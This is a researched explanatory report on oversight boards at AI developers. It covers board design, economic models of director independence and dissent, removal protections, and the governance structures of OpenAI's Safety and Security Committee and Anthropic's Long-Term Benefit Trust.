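# Independent Oversight Boards at AI Developers and How Well They Work Across Countries

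## What oversight boards are and how to tell whether they work

An oversight board at an AI developer is a group whose job is to check the company's managers on safety or the public interest. Some are part of the company's board of directors and others are outside the company, and their powers range from giving advice to blocking decisions. Most readers want to know whether a small group of outsiders can stop an AI company from doing something unsafe. Large developers work in many countries, so a harder question is whether the group can still do this when the staff, the regulator and the subsidiary (a company that the parent company owns) are abroad, under another country's law.

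In September 2026, six US companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord on AI safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for an independent committee of each company's board of directors to oversee safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027.

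*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies that twelve developers had published. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on oversight by a risk committee of the board of directors, and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, scored 10% or less. These scores measure only the written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

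### Four forms of board

Company law puts the board of directors in charge of a company, and the board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The board can give a task such as safety to a committee of its directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can demand reports from managers. Committee members sit on the board that holds this power, but they may still be poorly informed. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them.

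A trust or foundation that chooses directors, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, influences the company indirectly, through the people it puts on the board of directors. Its influence extends to everything the directors decide, but appointing a new director is too slow a way to stop a release that is days away.

An external advisory board gives advice that the company may ignore, and its members are not directors. Axon, a US maker of tasers and other police equipment, had one called the AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board, whose eleven members held two official meetings a year. Other external boards make binding decisions, which a contract obliges the company to follow. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board of this kind that Schuett and colleagues could find in 2023. A company that defies such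 a contract faces, at worst, a claim for breach of contract.

A board's name doesn't reliably show what kind of body it is. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but its members are the company's general counsel, its head of technology risk and two managers responsible for AI policy. Stelling and colleagues sensibly count it as a management committee.

Boards also differ from evaluators, auditors and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual distinction between the first two. An evaluator measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are true or that the company meets a standard. Both report findings and leave others to decide what to do about them. An oversight board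 is one of the bodies that should receive those findings and press managers to act. A regulator can compel a company to act, but its power comes from statute and usually ends at the borders of the territory whose laws it enforces. A board's power comes from the company's own charter or from a contract. On paper, it can therefore oversee the company in other countries, but whether it does so in practice is a major question.

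In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a paper on supervising AI systems, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control, using terms from research on company boards. Control is the capacity to start, limit or end an action. Oversight means watching what other people do without doing it oneself. They argue that any oversight meant to prevent harm must be backed by control. A board that learns of a dangerous release therefore needs either a veto, meaning the power to stop or delay a decision without anyone else's consent, or quick access to somebody who has one.

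### The design choices

Much of the current discussion starts from a 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues, written after ethics boards at Google and Axon had collapsed. They divide the design of a board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources.

They list six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the directors, overseeing model releases, helping to assess particular risks, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting the company's ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. They give particular weight to releases because a company can still hold back a model at that point if it cannot reduce the risk. The choice of legal structure involves a trade-off between knowledge of the company and independence from it. Employees who sit on an internal board know the company and hear about problems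 early, but senior management can disband the board, and its members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. Members of an external board can speak more freely but know less about the company.

Membership covers how people join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how much time they give and what the company pays them. The boards the paper compares had between 7 and 22 members. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which suits a board that gives occasional advice but would hardly pay for the weeks of work that a serious review of a new model takes. Decision rules matter because a high quorum (the number of members who must be present for a vote) or a unanimity requirement can leave a board unable to decide anything, and a board that cannot call its own emergency meetings will miss emergencies. Resources include money, information and access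 to outside experts.

Schuett and colleagues do not recommend a single design. They treat a board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates what other parts of the company should already be doing, and they attribute most of its value to its members' ability and willingness to pursue its purpose. They also expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would take power away from them. This could make it harder to learn from existing boards, since a company that accepts a strong one may have been unusually cautious to begin with.

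### Independence and dissent

An oversight board is independent if management does not control its appointments, removals, funding, information, staff or publications. A board can be independent in only some of these respects.

Managers who choose a board's members can choose people who agree with them. Even a distinguished member is co-opted if he or she owes the seat to the managers the board is supposed to check. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if its sitting members pick their successors, and they would forbid removing a member over the substance of a decision. They also worry that a company that pays a board directly will use the payments as leverage, so they prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead.

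Information may be the hardest of the six to secure. Managers can withhold a fact, send it late or bury it in a long document, and an outside board may never find out. Independent staff can partly address this. The Policing Project, an outside organisation, did research and drafted reports for Axon's board, so its members did not have to rely on Axon's employees for that work. On publication, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A board that needs a manager's permission to publish lacks the same assurance.

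Dissent is open disagreement with management or with the majority of the board. Members can express it by voting against a decision, refusing to approve it, speaking publicly or resigning. The effect of each depends on the board's powers. A committee with a veto can stop a release by refusing to approve it. Advisers have no veto, so their strongest options are to speak publicly or resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's advisory board resigned together in 2022 over a plan for drones armed with tasers. Resignation attracts attention, but a member can do it only once, and it leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

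### Effectiveness, and why silence is hard to read

A board's effectiveness is better defined as how far it changes what the developer does, in the direction of the board's mandate, compared with what management would have done alone. Schuett and colleagues instead call a board more effective the further it achieves its goals, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Their definition credits a board for the good behaviour of a company that would have behaved well anyway. Under the first definition, a board at a very safe company can have zero effect. The effect can also be negative, since Schuett and colleagues note that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they assume the board will catch what they miss.

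Nobody can observe what management would have done without a board, so a board's effect is hard to judge, especially when the board says nothing. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model ready for release, and its testers find that the model gives real help to people who break into computer networks. A fix would take six weeks. A board committee can veto releases, but the public record of its meeting shows only that it approved this one without objection. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that record.

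| What management would have done alone | What management proposed | What the committee did | Effect of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | Release at once | Approved without reading the test report | None |
| Fix the model first | Fix the model first | Read the report and approved | None |
| Release at once | Fix the model first, because it expected a refusal | Read the report and approved | A six-week delay and a safer model |

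An outsider who can test the released model will spot the first history because the flaw is still there. The other two look the same from outside, including the release date, but the committee made the difference in only one of them.

Weingast and Moran addressed this puzzle in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), which examined the complaint that Congress no longer controlled US regulatory agencies. The usual evidence was that Congress seldom held hearings about the agencies and approved their budgets and appointments with little scrutiny. Weingast and Moran replied that Congress would act the same way if the agencies were already doing what it wanted, with hearings as a "club behind the door" that it rarely had to use.

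To separate the two explanations, Weingast and Moran tested whether the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, changed its choice of cases as the views of the Senate subcommittee overseeing it changed. From 1964 to 1976 it did. When the subcommittee's members favored consumer protection more strongly, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer lending law and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. Then almost the whole subcommittee changed after the 1976 election. Its average score on a scale of support for liberal policies, their measure of its views, fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, and angry hearings followed. They saw the hearings as a sign of a temporary breakdown, in which the agency had many cases under way and could not change course quickly enough for its new overseers. The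 correlation does not prove control, since public opinion could have moved senators and officials alike, but it is much better evidence than a count of hearings.

The presidential veto shows the same pattern. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* distinguishes the power to veto from actual vetoes. Congress may rewrite a bill to avoid a veto, so the power can change laws even in years without one. A veto requires disagreement and some uncertainty, and it typically happens because Congress has misjudged what the president will accept. Presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but the share reached 20% for very important bills when the opposing party held Congress. By analogy, a board's refusals should cluster in a few high-stakes releases, so a low overall refusal rate would be little evidence of whether the board works.

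The comparison with Congress and presidents has limits. Agencies have reason to anticipate what Congress wants because it controls their budgets, and Congress anticipates what the president wants because the president can veto its bills. Managers have much less to fear from an advisory board with no veto, no budget of its own and no right to publish, so silence from such a board is more likely to mean that it had no influence. A board with co-opted members may also be silent because it wants what management wants. Even without a veto, an expected review may have some effect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest earlier in safeguards, though they offer this as a reason for audits and do not measure it.

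Cameron identifies another obstacle to measuring the veto's effect, which is that every president has had it, so nobody can compare laws made with it and laws made without it. Almost the same problem applies to oversight boards. Some AI developers don't have one, but comparing them with those that do wouldn't isolate the board's effect, because the companies chose whether to have one and differ in many other ways. The most telling evidence would be what managers proposed before they knew the board's view and what they changed afterwards, but companies seldom publish that.

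An answer therefore has to draw on several kinds of indirect evidence. Economic models predict when managers will give way in advance and when a board member will speak up, based on assumptions about what each of them wants. Founding documents and laws set out a board's powers but don't show whether anyone uses them. Case histories show open conflicts between boards and managers, but these are a skewed sample because they tend to happen when managers have failed to anticipate the board's reaction. Meta's Oversight Board has a long enough record to count how the company responded to its decisions, but those decisions concern posts and accounts. Statistics on company directors cover far more companies, nearly all of them in other industries. Experiments and surveys on speaking up compare people from different cultures, usually in settings with much less at stake than the release of a frontier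 model. Studies of transplants, the rules that one jurisdiction copies from another, deal most directly with whether a board designed in California could work in Seoul or Abu Dhabi, but most of the rules they examine were written for ordinary companies.

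## What economic models predict about independence and dissent

Three well-known economic models explain why directors who are free to oppose a chief executive might rarely do so. All three describe the board of an ordinary company whose owners want profit, so each has at least one assumption that may not hold at an AI developer.

### Why successful chief executives face softer boards

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors can keep a check on a chief executive who helps to choose them. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, set out the model's steps. The directors first infer the chief executive's ability from the company's results, and may replace him if the results are poor. If they want to keep him, they bargain with him over his future pay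 and who joins the board. The directors then decide whether to investigate his ability further, which takes effort, and may dismiss him if they find bad news. More independent directors are more willing to investigate. The chief executive wants a less independent board because he enjoys being in charge and an investigation can only raise his risk of losing the job. The better he looks compared with possible successors, the less independent the board he can negotiate.

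In this model, directors give up independence more readily than money because they think their present level of independence is the best one. A small move away from the best level costs the company almost nothing, whereas every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the independence given up, so that 1 point costs the company $1,000, 2 points cost $4,000 and 10 points cost $100,000. If the chief executive will accept $20,000 less pay for each point, the directors should keep conceding points until the next one costs more than $20,000. The tenth costs $19,000 and the eleventh $21,000, so they stop at ten, having given up $100,000 worth of oversight to save $200,000 in pay.

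The model has only two periods, but over a longer time these concessions could add up. Directors whom the chief executive helped to choose may see their own, lower level of independence as the right one, and the next concession will again seem small. This fits the model's prediction that independence declines the longer a chief executive stays. Hermalin and Weisbach's *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003) lists eight predictions and reports strong evidence for five, including this one.

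For an AI developer, the most doubtful assumption is that past results give directors the information they need. Profits are reported every quarter, but a reckless release may do no visible harm for years. A chief executive who takes a 2% risk of disaster with each release has an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without one. Until a disaster happens, he looks able and is hard to replace, so he can bargain for a less independent board. If the model is right about bargaining, the pressure on independence will be greatest at the fastest-growing companies, whether or not they are safe.

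Adams and colleagues also describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others in which directors may sensibly let a chief executive pursue a losing project, because the outcome shows how capable the executive is. This makes sense for a failed product but not for an AI model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Why a friendlier board may know more

Managers control much of what a board learns, which is the central problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005). In the model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him, and monitoring can lead them to overrule him. If he tells them what he knows, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for them to interfere. A stricter board interferes more, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management, because he shares more information with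 it.

Suppose a chief executive values advice on a risky release at 10 points and would lose 50 points if he were overruled. A strict board would overrule him in 30% of the cases it knew about, so he would lose 15 points on average by telling it, and he says nothing. A friendly board would overrule him in only 10% of cases, for an average loss of 5 points, so he tells it. Out of 100 risky releases, the friendly board stops 10 and the strict board stops none, unless someone else tells the strict board about the risks.

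The result changes if the strict board has its own source of information, such as testers who report to it directly. If this source reveals half the risks, the board stops 15 releases even when the chief executive tells it nothing. Silence therefore protects him less, and telling the board everything adds only 7.5 points to his expected loss, which is less than the advice is worth. He tells it everything, and the board stops 30 releases. In this example, he starts sharing what he knows once the board can discover more than a third of the risks by itself.

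The economic model assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice, which is doubtful at AI developers. The people who build a frontier model usually know far more about it than part-time overseers do. A chief executive who expects no useful advice has no reason to inform even a friendly board, and a board that is both friendly and uninformed is the worst combination. For AI developers, the economic model therefore supports giving an oversight board its own information more than it supports filling the board with management's friends.

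Another argument against very strict boards comes from a model by Almazan and Suarez, summarized by Adams and colleagues. In the model, a chief executive can make a demanding effort that helps the company only if he stays. If the directors can dismiss him, or cut his pay by threatening to, whenever a better opportunity appears, he may not make the effort. A safety program that takes years to produce results could suffer in the same way. However, this argument concerns the power to dismiss a chief executive, so it has little force against a committee that can only delay a release.

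### Why boards look passive until the news is bad

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, models a board on which each director has some private information about how good the managers are. A director who reveals bad news risks losing her seat if she turns out to be in the minority, so she waits until the news is so bad that her colleagues have probably noticed too. As a result, the board supports management almost all the time and then turns against it quite suddenly.

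Suppose each of seven directors thinks there is a 10% chance that managers are hiding a serious flaw in a model. One director then notices a weak warning sign, which she would see 70% of the time if there were a flaw and 30% of the time if there weren't. Her estimate rises to 21%. To win a vote, she needs at least three of her six colleagues to have seen a similar sign and to support her, which has about a 39% chance of happening. If losing her seat would be as bad for her as winning would be good, she keeps quiet. A much stronger sign, which she would see 95% of the time with a flaw and 5% without, raises her estimate to 68% and her chance of enough support to 71%, so she speaks up.

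Silence does the most harm when all seven directors have seen a weak sign of a flaw. If they shared what they knew, they would be about 98% sure of the flaw, but each alone is only 21% sure, so all stay silent and the model is released. This is another reason not to take a board's silence as approval.

Warther's assumption that each director has private information is doubtful for many oversight boards. If the members all read the same briefing from managers, they have little information to pool, and even members willing to dissent cannot object to a flaw that the briefing leaves out.

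### How copying makes a vote worthless

Separate judgment also makes a majority vote more reliable than one person's opinion. Suppose seven directors must decide whether a model is safe to release. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right about 87% of the time, because four or more directors are unlikely to be wrong at once.

Now suppose some of the seven members copy the chief executive, who is also right 70% of the time. The majority is right 84% of the time if two copy him and 77% if three do. If four copy him, they always form the majority, so the board is right only 70% of the time and has no effect on the company's decisions. The three independent members would be right 78% of the time if they voted without the other four, so the board would do better without them.

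Board members can copy a chief executive without meaning any harm. They may owe him their seats, or they may trust his expertise. Counting the members with no formal ties to the company would not show which of them defer to him out of trust.

### When a board member will dissent

A member's decision to dissent can be written as a comparison. She dissents if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that her dissent changes the outcome, V is what the better outcome is worth to her, and C is her expected personal cost. In a simple version, C is the chance that she loses her seat multiplied by what the loss would cost her.

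Suppose a member of a safety board thinks a release is dangerous and would pay $200,000 of her own money to stop it. If she dissents, she has a 5% chance of stopping the release and a 40% chance of losing her seat. The seat is worth $60,000 to her, of which $40,000 is pay and the rest is reputation and influence. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. A fixed term cuts her chance of removal to 10%. An ally on the board raises her chance of success to 15%. Secure pay lets her keep the $40,000 even if she loses the seat.

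| Situation | Expected gain | Expected personal cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | 40% × $60,000 = $24,000 | Stays silent |
| Fixed term | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | 10% × $60,000 = $6,000 | Dissents |
| An ally | 15% × $200,000 = $30,000 | 40% × $60,000 = $24,000 | Dissents |
| Secure pay | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | 40% × $20,000 = $8,000 | Dissents |

Each change alone is enough to make her dissent in this example, but that depends on the numbers. If her chance of success were 2%, the expected gain would be $4,000, and neither a fixed term nor secure pay would be enough alone. Together they would cut her cost to $2,000, and she would dissent. Unlike the other two changes, an ally raises her chance of success. Laboratory experiments on conformity can test whether an ally also makes speaking up less unpleasant.

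The chance that dissent succeeds depends heavily on the other members. On the board of seven who judge separately, one member's vote decides the outcome only when the other six split evenly, which happens about 19% of the time. If four members copy the chief executive, the votes of the other three never decide anything, and job security can't change that. Dissent is then worthwhile only if it has another effect, such as persuading a colleague or alerting the public.

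V also differs between members, and a fixed term protects those who don't care about the board's purpose as well as those who do. Dissent can even benefit a member. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that directors can gain from a reputation as good monitors, but also from one for not making trouble for chief executives. A safety researcher whose colleagues admire public resignations may gain from resigning, even if staying and objecting would do more to change the company's decisions.

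### Protecting safety overseers from removal

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed protections that would change several parts of this calculation. A year earlier, OpenAI's directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of them lost their seats. Caputo argued that the directors' independence was not enough, because they depended on staff whom the chief executive controlled.

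Under OpenAI's procedures at the time, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to managers and directors. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the directors. Membership rotated every year, and the procedures did not protect members from removal. The directors could veto managers' decisions, but the group could recommend doing nothing about a risk the testers had found.

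Caputo based the proposal on the US independent agency, a government body whose heads the president could traditionally dismiss only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the bank pays its costs from interest on securities instead of asking Congress for money. Caputo would similarly protect AI developers' safety teams from removal and pay for them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The directors would ratify appointments, and the teams would report to them directly. The first two measures make dissent less risky. Direct reporting makes dissent more likely to succeed and gives directors the separate source of information that they lack in Adams and Ferreira's model.

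Caputo acknowledged that such teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go toward the benefits of AI. He also thought that outside regulation would still be necessary, and that the OpenAI dispute showed that even strong internal structures might fail. In the economic models, managers may also tell protected overseers less. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) found that long tenure can worsen deadlock in a model of boards that vote repeatedly. Directors who disagree about what should come next may block a change that all of them consider an improvement, so the board can end up keeping a chief executive whom every director thinks is bad.

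Caputo's analogy used the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples, but its legal basis has since changed. In 1935 the US Supreme Court upheld the trade commissioners' protections against removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and held that the president may dismiss the commissioners at will. The majority argued mainly that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. On the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four, citing the independence of the country's first national banks.

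These rulings concern the limits Congress can place on a president, so they don't stop a private company from protecting its overseers. The accountability argument is also weaker inside a company, where managers answer to shareholders who may want a faster release. Caputo similarly distinguished an executive that serves the public from a company whose profit motive can conflict with the public good. Still, someone has to be able to remove an incompetent or corrupt overseer. The Court also observed that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. Overseers free of the chief executive could likewise come to depend on whoever appoints and pays them.

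The two cases also show that a protected official can lose her seat long before a court decides whether the removal was lawful. Rebecca Slaughter, the trade commissioner, was out of office for much of her case because the Supreme Court suspended an order reinstating her. Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor, stayed in office, and the Court held that the president owed her notice and a hearing before removing her. An AI developer can release a model in days, so reinstating a safety overseer a year later would do very little good. For its protections to work, a company would need to keep members in office during any dispute and define the grounds for removal narrowly. In Cook's case, the government argued that "cause" covered any concern the president had about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The Court rejected this as too lenient but did not fully define the term.

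Voting rules offer another protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts, so that the president's party would need the consent of at least one member of the other party. The same idea could help the board on which four of seven members copy the chief executive. If a release needs five votes instead of four, at least one of the three independent members must agree. The chance that the board approves a dangerous model then falls from 30% to 20%, while the chance that it approves a safe one falls only from 70% to 68%. Requiring six votes lowers the chances to 6% for a dangerous model and 55% for a safe one. The rule works only if a release needs the board's approval. If the board must vote to stop a release, a supermajority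 requirement makes it easier for managers to go ahead.

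## What the founding documents at OpenAI and Anthropic allow

The documents that set up a board should show whether releases need its approval or go ahead unless it votes to stop them. OpenAI relies on a committee of directors at the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and Anthropic on a trust that elects most of its directors. The same questions apply to both: who appoints, removes and pays the members, what managers must tell them, what they can stop, who can change the rules, and how much of this the public can check.

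### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman was one of its first members, so the chief executive sat on a committee that oversaw his own work. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety procedures and recommended, among other things, that it become independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced this change and listed four members, not including Altman. The chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

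Under the 2024 rules, managers brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and report to it regularly, including on problems that appear after release. The committee approves the framework that sets launch criteria and also meets the safety and security teams. These meetings give it some information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, although the teams still work for him. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the committee having its own testers or budget, or say how much its members are paid.

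The committee's power to stop a release was less clear. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It was unclear whether the committee could order a delay by itself, which would give it a veto, or needed the full board's agreement. In the second case, the committee's four members would have had to persuade two more directors on the board of ten.

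### What the attorneys general required

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the foundation controls. The safety and security committee now belongs to the foundation's board and, according to the foundation, covers all of OpenAI. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had spent a year reviewing the plan. They had a say over the nonprofit's control of the business because state attorneys general supervise charities.

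Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published her terms that month in a statement of no objection, which settled the question left open by the 2024 wording. The committee can require managers to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and cannot sit on OpenAI Group's, but may observe its meetings. Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation needed at least two directors, including the chair, who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a separate agreement with the company.

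On paper, the committee has a veto. If it orders a halt to a release and the managers of OpenAI Group refuse, the foundation's directors can replace the directors of OpenAI Group, who can replace the chief executive. If the foundation's directors do nothing, an attorney general can go to court, but the release would probably happen before the court ruled.

The middle step is the weak one because many of the same people sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, and the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments of David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the US bank BNY, to both at once. Directors with two seats would vote on whether to remove themselves, possibly over a release they had already supported. Requiring at least two foundation directors without a second seat ensures that someone can object, but on a board of ten those two could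 be outvoted eight to two.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the business is planning, whereas a wholly separate foundation might learn of a release too late. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards would predict that managers share more information with such directors. The chair's right to observe OpenAI Group's meetings is an attempt to get that information without the divided loyalty of serving on both boards.

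The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent committee of each company's board. OpenAI's committee belongs to the foundation that controls the company, not to the board of OpenAI Group. That probably makes it more independent, but it is unclear whether it is the kind of committee the accord describes.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, and Longterm Wiki, an automatically checked database, lists Kolter as one too. If Kolter was the only director already in that position, Christiano's appointment met Delaware's two-director requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

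Christiano knows far more about the technology than most outside directors. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust.

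Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A board member who believes this has much to gain from stopping a dangerous release, so the personal consequences of dissent would have to be severe to keep him quiet. Publishing his view before his first vote also made silence more awkward for him. But some critics in the AI safety community expect his association with OpenAI to stop him from speaking frankly about it.

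He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That test is sensible for a company but hard to apply to a committee that meets in private. If OpenAI delays a model, outsiders may not learn whether Christiano insisted on the delay or managers had already decided to wait.

He has kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation states that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's tests from a conflict of interest, but it also keeps a leading expert away from them. It does not limit his work for OpenAI's committee, and he still knows whatever he learned about competitors' models before he joined.

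### Anthropic's trust and how it works

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to fix a gap in company law. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can hold them to it, by electing, removing or suing them. Anthropic's 2023 announcement described the trust as a new kind of shareholder. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors but gives it no meaningful share of the profits. At first it could elect one of the five directors, and it was to elect a majority within four years.

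Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their successors. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, but Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe this as a duty to consider management's views, not a management veto. The three lawyers helped design the trust, so their account is informed but hardly neutral.

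Of the five trustees Anthropic's board picked for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, only Neil Buddy Shah remains. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed four trustees in 2026: Shah, who chairs the trust; Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Other trustees chose most of the current members, which makes them less co-opted than the first group.

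Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as a form of accountability, because the trustees frequently reassess one another. But a trustee who irritates the other four can also lose the seat within a year. A Federal Reserve governor's 14-year term protects a lone dissenter much better. The short term does less harm when the trustees agree with one another and disagree with management, since management cannot vote on their reappointment.

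Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The published descriptions of the trust don't cover who pays the trustees for their time, or how much. By contrast, Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust.

The trustees' rights to information are fairly strong. Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company, and they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, such as those that would expose customers' confidential information or whose burden would clearly outweigh their value. But trustees have to know what to ask for, and they are unlikely to request a worrying test result they have never heard of.

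The trust can't itself stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Its role is to select directors and advise the board and management. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they could advise against releasing it. If the directors ignored that advice, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected, and the new directors could order managers to hold the model back or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news service, reports from the 2026 prospectus that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Anthropic has said it doesn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, only in long-range questions such as whether managers have good reasons to test future models carefully.

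### The share sale and the founders' vote

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company set the offer price at $83 a share, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The sale raised about $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record. The prospectus, the legal document a company files before such a sale, set up five classes of shares.

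| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with few other votes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on those matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters |
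| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide any general shareholder vote. The founders' holdings listed by the newspaper total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, worth roughly $141 billion at the sale price. That is about an eighth of the company's value, so the founders' share of the voting power is about four times their share of the ownership.

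The founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, but each would still keep around $4 billion. Their special vote could protect safety from impatient investors, as Anthropic says, but it would protect the founders equally well if they wanted to hurry. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

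The arrangement begins to end when two or fewer of the co-founders, or their successors, remain. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, a US news site, the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders will elect only about a third of the directors concerned each year. This makes a hostile takeover slower and bad directors harder to remove.

The board of directors now also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both come from outside Anthropic's management, but press accounts of the prospectus mention no power to veto a release. Because the committee has only two members, either one could hold up a release that needed its approval, but both would have to agree if stopping a release required a vote to object.

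Going public has allowed many more investors to sue to enforce Anthropic's mission. Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with the public interest, but only if they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares. At the sale price, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion. The law still gives directors wide latitude, and members of the public without shares can't sue.

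### Who controls the seventh seat

Press accounts of the prospectus differ on how many of the seven directors the trust elects. Reuters reporters who had seen an early copy put the number at four in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and a director the company had not yet named. On the day trading began, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also put the number at four.

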